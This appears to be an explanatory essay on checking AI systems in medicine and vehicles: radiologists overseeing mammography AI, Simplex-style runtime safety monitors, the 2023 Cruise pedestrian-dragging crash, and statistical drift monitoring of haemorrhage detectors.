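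Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist estimates one patient's chance of having it at 10%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The AI's odds are 2 to 3, six times the base odds of 1 to 9. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 19%. But the radiologist may already have considered the evidence that raised the AI's estimate, such as a faint shadow, and would then be counting it twice. In the experiment, when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

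Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias as they define it. The finding is consistent with the mammography experiments, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight in general and still accept some of its errors. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's answers with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its answer.

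The experiment shows that displaying uncertainty is not enough to make readers handle it well. Radiologists may also mishandle the colour-coded confidence level that a panel of networks can give them. The experiment does not show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it, because no group saw the AI's answer as a plain yes or no without probabilities.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people doing a fact-checking task put in less effort when the AI displayed high confidence in its prediction. If radiologists do the same, they will check least carefully when the AI is confident but wrong, which is when a monitor is most needed.

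Radiologists' confidence in their own judgement may matter too. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists. Among those who were equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from using it, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. The link was not statistically significant in several of the paper's additional checks.

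Pesapane's team also tried showing readers a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, readers followed 17.8% of the altered ratings instead of 36.1%. This is promising, but the heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

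### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

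Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared (the specificity). Interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's results make it unlikely that AI increases the interval cancer rate by more than about 18%. About 90% of examinations needed only one radiologist, and the total reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

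The same review reports that cancer detection was higher in Denmark and Germany after AI entered routine screening. In the German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. These studies were not randomised, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

The Swedish trial is good evidence for using this combination of AI and radiologists. But it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because the AI may have increased the number of cancers found by pointing out ones the radiologists would have missed.

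The trial's total of 80.5% could come with very different levels of coverage. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and radiologists accept every correct mark. If the AI marks 800 of the cancers, the radiologists need to find only 5 of the other 200 to reach that total, a coverage of 2.5%. If the AI marks 700, they need to find 105 of the other 300, a coverage of 35%.

The difference would matter if the AI got worse, perhaps after a hospital changed its scanners. If the AI then marked 200 fewer cancers and the radiologists' coverage stayed the same, the combined figure would fall to 61% in the first case and 67.5% in the second. A hospital that relies on radiologists to protect patients from a failing AI therefore needs to know their coverage. To measure it, the hospital must look separately at the cancers the AI missed, as Taib and colleagues did.

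### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's result, calling this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer." His own experiment gives this advice little support. For half of the altered cases, readers answered before seeing the AI's rating, and in 33.9% of these cases they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. When the AI's rating came first, readers followed it in 36.1% of cases, a difference of only four cases out of 180.

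The 36.1% can include readers who would have made the same mistake without the AI, while the 33.9% counts only those who changed a correct answer. So strictly comparable figures might make reading first look even less useful.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, readers also answered before seeing the AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The losses are smaller than in the mammography experiments, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to readers answering first.

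A clear advantage of reading first is that it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought without the AI. The hospital can then find the cases where the radiologist's answer differed from the AI's and check which was right. Asking radiologists to think first without recording an answer loses most of this benefit.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. According to DOTmed, they recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, against 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. Separate readings prevent the AI from influencing the radiologists'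 initial judgement, but radiologists may then dismiss the AI's result when it is right.

### Rare disease, workload and loss of skill

Reader studies contain far more disease and AI errors than ordinary screening. In the Swedish trial's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, including cancers found after screening. If an AI missed a fifth of these cancers, an invented but reasonable figure, a radiologist would see one such miss in about 600 examinations, whereas Taib's readers saw one in roughly every four examinations.

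In ordinary screening, an unmarked mammogram is nearly always free of cancer, so trusting the AI is nearly always right. Radiologists get little practice at spotting the exceptions, like people supervising any reliable machine. Coverage could therefore be lower in a clinic than in the laboratory, though these experiments cannot show by how much. Because cancer is rare, most marked mammograms are also false alarms, and radiologists learn to dismiss the marks. This may partly explain the low recall rate in ScreenTrustCAD.

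The effect of AI on workload depends on how a hospital uses it. Most of the saving in Sweden came from using one radiologist instead of two, so it does not show that each reading became faster. Taib and colleagues found a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. They want manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Lowering the threshold would add marks, so this requires a better network.

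Time pressure could also make radiologists more likely to accept the AI's answer. Pesapane's team suggests this as one reason heatmaps did not prevent more errors, but their experiment did not test it. The question matters more with single reading, because there is often no second person to notice what the first missed.

Long-term use may also weaken the skills clinicians need to check the AI. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps, some of which can become cancerous. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centres began using it. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

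Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the centres during the same months. It also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort, since doctors used to AI may search less carefully when working without it.

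Either explanation would be a problem for a hospital that treats its doctors as the fallback. If the hospital found a fault in the AI and switched it off, patients could get a worse examination than they would have before the hospital bought it.

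## Automatic checks on the behaviour of the whole system

An automatic monitor can keep a car from hitting a wall without checking whether a neural network has interpreted the camera image correctly. It can use the car's speed, the distance to the wall and the strength of the brakes to calculate whether the car can still stop, and brake just before it is too late. Unlike human monitors, it is not affected by boredom or automation bias. However, inaccurate measurements can make its calculation wrong.

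### A trusted controller in reserve

The standard design for such a monitor has four parts:

1. A learned controller runs the machine in normal use. It performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it always behaves safely.
2. A trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough to analyse fully. In a car, it might do nothing except brake.
3. A monitor tests, many times a second, whether the machine is about to leave the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep it safe.
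4. A switch sends one controller's commands to the motors and brakes, and changes over when the monitor raises an alarm.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, originally to let engineers try new control software on a running machine without putting the machine at risk. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

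The third part depends on a careful definition of "safe". Engineers first list the unsafe states, such as touching an obstacle. They then work out the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the trusted controller can avoid the unsafe states from then on. R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 5 metres from a wall, has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the collision.

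If x is the machine's current state and Δ is the time until the next check, the rule is:

accept if every state that the machine could reach from x within Δ is in R; otherwise switch

If the machine starts in R, either it remains there until the next check or the trusted controller takes over while recovery is still possible. By repeating this argument for each check, engineers can prove that the machine never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or faulty. But the engineers must have calculated R correctly, the monitor must measure x accurately, and the switch and the trusted controller must work.

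### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard describes how to surround a complex function, which may be a neural network, with safety monitors, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers apply the strictest engineering methods to these surrounding parts, which are small enough for those methods to work.

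In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues built a demonstration based on this standard, using a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They combined several different monitors and showed that the architecture could keep the aircraft safe when the network was defective. A demonstration like this shows that the parts work together, but not what share of errors the monitors would catch in service.

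The best-known system of this type in service monitors a human pilot. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which continually calculates a recovery manoeuvre and compares its path with a stored map of the terrain. If it is almost too late to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft level and climbs, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots.

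The designers of the F-16 system gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance came last because pilots would switch off a system that needlessly interrupted low flying. The system also has an advantage over a car, because mountains do not move and it can locate them from a map without having to recognise anything in a camera image.

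### A stopping-distance check

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set comes from a formula. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The car is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away.

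The monitor has to act slightly earlier, because the learned controller may accelerate before the next check. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car could have covered 1.5 metres and reached 15.3 m/s, and it would then need about 27.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at about 28.7 metres. A slower monitor would need a larger margin and would interrupt normal driving more often.

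The assumed braking strength matters more than the timing. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 35.6 metres to stop, so a monitor set for 6 m/s² would accept distances too short for the car to stop. If the engineers always assume the worst road, the car will brake early and keep long gaps even on dry days.

The check is less restrictive when the vehicle ahead is moving, because that vehicle also needs distance to stop. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and the one ahead cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², it will cover at least 14.1 metres before stopping. The required gap then falls to about 12.2 metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, uses a fuller version of this calculation.

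### When to switch back

The original Simplex design concentrated on taking control away from the complex controller. In their work on a "neural Simplex" architecture, Dung Phan and colleagues noted that the trusted controller traditionally keeps control permanently after taking over, and that few researchers had studied how to return control to the complex controller. Permanent takeover is safe, but one false alarm can end a journey.

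Returning control as soon as the check passes causes a different problem. Suppose the learned controller in the example is ignoring the obstacle. The trusted controller takes over at 28.7 metres and brakes. When the car has slowed to about 3.5 m/s, with 3.4 metres left, the check passes again because a slow car needs little room to stop. The learned controller resumes and accelerates towards the obstacle, and the monitor intervenes again. The car would not hit anything if every measurement were exact, but it would lurch forward repeatedly with almost no margin.

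A better rule sets a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. The monitor might require that the controller could not trigger another alarm for several seconds, and that this has been true for some time. This gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching. However, the controller that resumes control is the one that caused the alarm, and it may repeat the error.

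Phan and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network while the trusted controller is in charge. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) tried a related idea in a small simulation. When accuracy over the latest 1,000 inputs fell below 90%, or the robot broke its safety or time limits, a duplicate component retrained the network and calculated new controller settings. On inputs unlike the original training data, the robot's average chance of completing one step of its route without a collision was 90.5% with these repairs and 78.6% without them. Replacing the unrepaired network with random guesses gave 81.2%.

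However, the degraded network controlled the robot until the new network was ready. This kept the robot moving, but Simplex does the opposite after an alarm. A safer combination would let a trusted controller run the machine during the repair, and test the new network before giving it control.

### Obstacles that perception never reports

In most cars, the distance in the stopping calculation comes from perception software, which often contains a neural network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor compares the 26.25-metre stopping distance with the distance to an object further away, or has nothing to compare it with, so the check passes until the car hits her. If the network instead reports her late, when she is only 20 metres away, the monitor brakes at once, but the car still hits her at about 8.7 m/s.

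The safety proof does not cover this failure because it assumes that the monitor knows the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Its controller included the braking rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when the simulator supplied the true positions, but it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 of them when two neural networks estimated the positions from images.

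Those 45 were all the scenarios with fog or rain, and the car was safe in all nine clear-weather scenarios. The researchers had deliberately made the fog and rain severe, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur on real roads. They show, however, that a sound braking rule gives little protection when perception is poor.

A separate sensor can close part of this gap if its measurements reach the monitor without passing through the primary network. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so simple software can detect an object on the road ahead without identifying it. Volvo's automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off in the Tempe car, used radar in this way.

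The engineers must then decide what the car should do when the sources disagree. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the basic options. An OR rule reports an object if either source does, and an AND rule only if both do. With three or more sources, the car can require a set number of them to agree.

For example, a camera network might miss 1% of obstacles and report a false one in 0.5% of clear scenes, while a radar misses 2% and reports a false one in 1%. If their errors are unrelated, the two rules give:

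| | Missed obstacles | False obstacles in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.5% |
| Radar alone | 2% | 1% |
| OR rule | 0.02% | about 1.5% |
| AND rule | about 3% | 0.005% |

The OR rule misses one-fiftieth as many obstacles as the camera alone but triples the false alarms. The AND rule makes the ride smoother but a collision much more likely. A safety monitor should normally use the OR rule, perhaps limited to objects directly in the car's path to reduce false alarms. The 0.02% miss rate is a best case, because heavy rain can degrade both sensors and the car's own body may hide an object from both.

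### Forecasting a violation

The stopping-distance check works because engineers can write a formula for how a car brakes. They may not have one as simple for a machine whose path depends on a long series of network outputs. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained a second model to forecast whether the machine would soon break a safety requirement.

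Their monitor forecasts the behaviour of the whole machine, so it can ignore harmless network errors. In one of their examples, a car's network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, but the car still keeps a safe distance. A monitor that forecasts collisions would not raise an alarm in this case, unlike one that looks for wrong labels. Their method also does not need access to the network's training data or internal activity, which suppliers often withhold.

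They tested the method mainly on an aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A small neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers accordingly. One requirement is to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. At each moment, the researchers calculate

y = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m

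so that y is negative while the aircraft is safe, and zero or positive when it breaks the requirement. A second requirement limits its heading error to 5 degrees.

The forecasting model receives the recent values of y, the network's recent outputs and a description of the conditions, such as the time of day and cloud cover. It then predicts a range of possible values of y for each of the next three seconds. The monitor can use the pessimistic end of that range, such as the 99.5th percentile, where the predicted chance of a worse value is 0.5%. If the chosen value reaches zero at any point in the three seconds, the monitor raises an alarm.

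The researchers ran 1,996 simulated taxiing scenarios averaging 200 seconds each. They also used 175 short driving episodes in which a network had to keep a car near the centre of its lane. Of the four forecasting models they compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer did best overall.

| Requirement | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
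| | 99.5th percentile | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of lane centre | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The figure of 100.0% is rounded, as the model missed an average of 17 violations out of about 49,000. The pessimistic forecasts caught many more violations of the other two requirements but also raised many more false alarms.

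The heading forecasts look much worse than the position forecasts partly because violations were much rarer in the heading test. The published counts imply that about 49,000 of roughly 80,000 three-second windows in the position test contained a violation, compared with about 2,300 in the heading test. At the 99.5th percentile, the monitor wrongly raised an alarm in roughly 13% of the safe windows in the position test and 6% in the heading test. Most heading alarms were still false because there were so few real violations, and a well-designed aircraft would have even fewer.

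The position test was also easy in two ways. The network often followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and Sharifi and colleagues did not separate new violations from ones already under way. It is easy to predict that an aircraft 6 metres off course will still be too far away a second later. The researchers also trained the model on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last part of the same run, so the results do not show how well it would work in a new scenario.

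The researchers chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 mph. Many drivers need longer, as the takeover studies showed, so a three-second warning suits automatic braking better than a handover. Accuracy generally fell when they extended the forecast to 12 seconds. The calculation took only about 2 milliseconds, but it ran on a data-centre processor, not on the kind of computer an aircraft would carry.

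The method also needs an accurate value of y while the machine is running. For an aircraft on a runway, satellite positioning can provide it independently of the camera network. For a car approaching a pedestrian, y would depend on the distance to the pedestrian. If the primary network supplied this distance and failed to detect the pedestrian, the forecast would be wrong for the same reason as the stopping-distance check.

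### Correcting perception at run time

Miao, Darir and Mitra accept that the perception network will make errors and try to estimate how large they could be. Suppose the network reports that the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away. If the network can give the same report in fog when the true distance is anywhere from 25 to 45 metres, the controller should act as if the distance were 25 metres. With the figures from the earlier example, the car would brake if the vehicle ahead were stationary.

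To find the range, they let a simulated car drive for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and network estimates. They used these to train a Bayesian neural network, whose internal numbers are probability distributions instead of fixed values. When the researchers query it repeatedly with the same estimate y, it gives a spread of states that could have produced y. They call this set M⁻¹(y). The software then chooses

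x̂ = the state in M⁻¹(y) and R with the highest risk score

where R is again a set of states that a suitable controller can keep safe. The ordinary controller receives the measurements that would correspond to x̂, so the engineers do not have to redesign it.

Miao and colleagues proved that this keeps the car safe under three main assumptions. The first is that the controller would be safe with perfect perception, which is consistent with their 54 safe runs. The second is that M⁻¹(y) always contains the true state. The third is that a command that is safe in one state is also safe in any less risky state.

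The third assumption is reasonable for the distance to a vehicle ahead, since braking that is hard enough for a gap of 25 metres is also hard enough for one of 45. It is less convincing for steering. A car that appears to be near the left edge of its lane should steer right, but that is the wrong command if the car is really near the right edge. Hard braking can also be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

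With the correction, the car was safe in 33 (73%) of the 45 scenarios that had previously failed, and it remained safe in the nine that had succeeded. In the 12 that still failed, the true state fell outside the predicted set at some point, so the second assumption did not hold. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, although a brief miss does not necessarily cause a crash.

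Journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In clear weather, when no correction was necessary, they still took 1.0% to 4.6% longer. These delays are modest given how many failures the system avoided, but every scenario involved following another vehicle, so the tests did not measure how often the system would brake unnecessarily on an empty road.

The method is most promising for errors of degree, such as a distance estimate that is 10 metres too long. It can help with a missed object only if the training data include cases where a road that seemed empty had an object on it. Treating every foggy road as possibly blocked would be safe, but it would in effect mean not using the car in fog.

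### Designing the fallback

Each of these monitors is useful only if the fallback leaves the machine safer than it was. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its fallback might be to climb, circle or return to a known route. A taxiing aircraft or a car can brake, but a car stopped in a fast lane or across a railway line may still be in danger.

Many automated cars therefore try to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and parking. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the condition is only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and nobody has to show that the risk is as low as possible.

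The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) described five levels of fallback, matched to the severity of a malfunction, in a report filed with a California regulator. At the first level, the car kept working until the end of its shift. At the second, it finished its current trip under tighter limits, and at the third it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. At the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

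With this scale, a minor fault does not stop a car in traffic. But the scale ranks how well the car can still drive, and a car with no faults may be in a situation where any movement is dangerous. Pulling over also requires far more information than stopping, including where the kerb is, which lane the car is in and whether its path is clear. If a perception error caused the emergency, a fallback that relies on the same perception is not a trusted controller in the Simplex sense.

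### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. She survived with severe injuries.

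The report Cruise filed came from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman combined the timelines in the two documents. The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before she came into contact with the car, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently.

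The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before contact. According to Exponent's calculations, braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object occupying the road. Because this check did not depend on recognition, it triggered hard braking even though the software no longer reliably identified a pedestrian. However, it acted too late to prevent the impact at 18.6 mph.

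The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. Its collision software could then either keep it still or make it pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that this depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over.

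Part of the reason was that she was low and close to the car, where its body blocked much of the lidar's view. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. A second error made the manoeuvre pointless as well as harmful. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the car had misjudged its location and did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb.

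The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected while it was moving, too late to prevent the manoeuvre. A different monitor stopped the car after the pedestrian's body resisted its motion and made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

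In this case, a simple comparison between the wheels' speed and the car's motion detected the problem after the more elaborate perception system had failed. It did so without identifying the cause, as a system-level check should. But it was slow. The wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after first contact, the malfunction response began at 5.8 seconds, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault that caused the crash. The components worked as their designers intended, but the design did not cover the situation. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but another type of misjudged impact could still lead a car to move when it should not.

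Some Cruise employees argued that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an unusual sequence of events. They may be right about the first impact, but engineers do not need to foresee the whole sequence to write a rule that a car must not move after hitting something that could be a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should wait for remote confirmation in such cases, which would have prevented the dragging.

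The choice can be expressed as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car, H the harm from moving in that case, and W the cost of waiting for a person to check. The car should wait if

p × H > W

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should wait whenever the probability that moving would drag someone is above one in 10,000. The Cruise car had just struck an object it could not identify, in the place where it had lost track of a pedestrian, so the probability was far higher than that.

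A car that waits for confirmation depends on its remote staff, and the San Francisco power cut showed that this can cause serious problems when hundreds of cars need help at once. Collisions that may involve a person are much rarer and usually unrelated to one another, so a company could give requests about them priority and answer them promptly with few extra staff.

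## Tracking performance across many cases

A stopping-distance check covers one car at one moment. A hospital or a robotaxi company can also look for drift across hundreds or thousands of cases. This can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a tool that gives more false alarms on one make of scanner, but it cannot provide a warning about the current case.

The most direct way to track performance is to measure accuracy by comparing the network's outputs with answers that someone confirms later. Naveed and colleagues explain that where there are no such answers, engineers use changes in the inputs or outputs as proxies. For example, a hospital might start treating younger patients, which changes the inputs, or a tool might begin to flag more scans, which is a change in the outputs. A hospital with a panel of networks can also track how often the panel agrees with the primary network.

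### How long a fall in accuracy can stay hidden

Suppose an AI tool finds 90% of intracranial haemorrhages (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans of the head, and a hospital wants to know if this sensitivity falls to 80%. Only scans that truly show a haemorrhage can reveal the fall. The number of them that the hospital needs is

n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The answer is about 69 haemorrhages. At a prevalence of 5%, the hospital must collect about 1,380 scans to get them.

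To convert this into weeks, we need a realistic number of scans per week. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals over ten months, an average of about 49 a week at each hospital.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Haemorrhages needed | Scans needed | Weeks at one average hospital | Weeks for all 14 together |
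|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 | 103 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 20 | 400 | 8 | 0.6 |

A single hospital would therefore need more than six months to have a four in five chance of noticing that its tool was missing twice as many haemorrhages as before. In that time the tool would miss about 14 haemorrhages instead of 7. Pooling data from all 14 hospitals is much faster, but only if the tool has got worse everywhere. If the cause is a new scanner at one hospital, data from the other 13 will make the change harder to detect.

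Extra false alarms show up sooner because healthy patients are much more common. If the share of healthy scans that the tool wrongly flags rises from 5% to 10%, the same test needs about 150 healthy scans to detect the rise, or roughly three weeks at the average hospital.

The calculation also assumes that someone confirms the right answer for all 1,380 scans. The hospital can't save work by checking only the flagged ones, because any missed haemorrhages are in the unflagged scans.

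### Control charts

A hospital that repeats this test on every new batch of scans will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The hospital may also be slow to notice a sudden failure, because it has to wait for a full batch before it gets a result. Control charts, which factories adopted in the 1920s to catch production faults, can address both problems.

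One type, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each confirmed haemorrhage, the software updates it:

new S = the larger of 0 and (S + w)

If the tool missed the haemorrhage, w = ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. If it found the haemorrhage, w = ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. Each value compares the result's probability at 80% sensitivity with its probability at 90%. While the tool works normally, the decreases outweigh the increases and S stays near zero. At 80% sensitivity, S rises by an average of about 0.04 per haemorrhage.

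The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit. With a limit of 3, a working tool will cause a false alarm every few years at the average hospital. Five misses in a row will trigger the alarm, so if the tool stopped finding haemorrhages altogether, the hospital would know after about two weeks. A fall to 80% would still take roughly 50 to 60 haemorrhages to detect, or about five months. The chart is much better than batches at detecting a collapse, but only slightly better at detecting a modest decline.

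### Using radiology reports as the answers

Radiologists already write a report on every scan, so a hospital can compare the AI's results with those reports instead of paying someone to read the scans again. The reports are free text, but a language model can turn each one into a yes or no on whether the radiologist found the condition the AI looks for.

*RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, describes a working monitor of this kind. One component receives the AI's results, and a database adds the report on the scan when it is ready. Several language models then vote on whether the report describes a haemorrhage, and a statistical program calculates the AI's accuracy. The monitor ran for nine months on about 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals. Most hospitals have no such monitor and depend on the vendor to tell them if the tool has got worse.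 Regulators may require the vendor to monitor its product after sale.

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, used reports on a much larger scale, covering 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. A commercial detector from Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans, about 4%. A version of ChatGPT-4 Turbo read the reports, and radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases to establish the right answers. In those cases, the language model was correct every time it found a haemorrhage in a report and 98.8% of the time it found none.

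The most useful finding for a hospital is that the odds of a false positive from the detector were about seven times as high on Philips scanners and nearly four times as high on images with artefacts, such as blurring from movement. The exact ratios are uncertain with only 200 cases, but a radiologist who saw the same false positives one at a time might never connect them with the scanner.

According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 cases came from scans that the AI had flagged. Such a sample can show how many of the flags were correct, but not how many haemorrhages the detector missed, because it excludes scans that the AI did not flag. The 93.6% sensitivity that Rohren and colleagues report is that of the radiologists using the AI. If the sample contained only flagged scans, the radiologists reported 93.6% of the haemorrhages that the AI had already pointed out.

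Finding the misses requires searching the other 319,240 scans. If the detector had missed a hypothetical 1,000 haemorrhages, a random sample of 200 unflagged scans would contain fewer than one on average. Software can make the search practical by picking out the unflagged scans whose reports mention a haemorrhage.

However, a report includes only what the radiologist noticed. In the mammography experiments, readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. If a radiologist misses a haemorrhage in the same way, the report will match the AI's result and the monitor will count the AI's miss as correct. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their study, where the radiologists could also see the AI's results.

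Flanders and colleagues also found reports harder to interpret than Rohren and colleagues had. They compared nine language models and had radiologists review 1,726 reports, mainly those where the models' consensus differed from the AI detector's result. About 14% were too vague or incomplete to classify, such as those stating only that nothing had changed. Among the rest, the best model correctly identified 85% of the reports that described a haemorrhage and 72% of those that did not. These were mostly difficult cases, so the models should do better on ordinary reports. A common mistake was counting a scalp bruise as bleeding inside the skull.

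The choice of language model changed how good the detector appeared to be. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the same detector results scored 0.52 when GPT-4o read the reports and 0.57 when the researchers used the majority vote of all nine models. A hospital that switched language models halfway through the year could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the detector.

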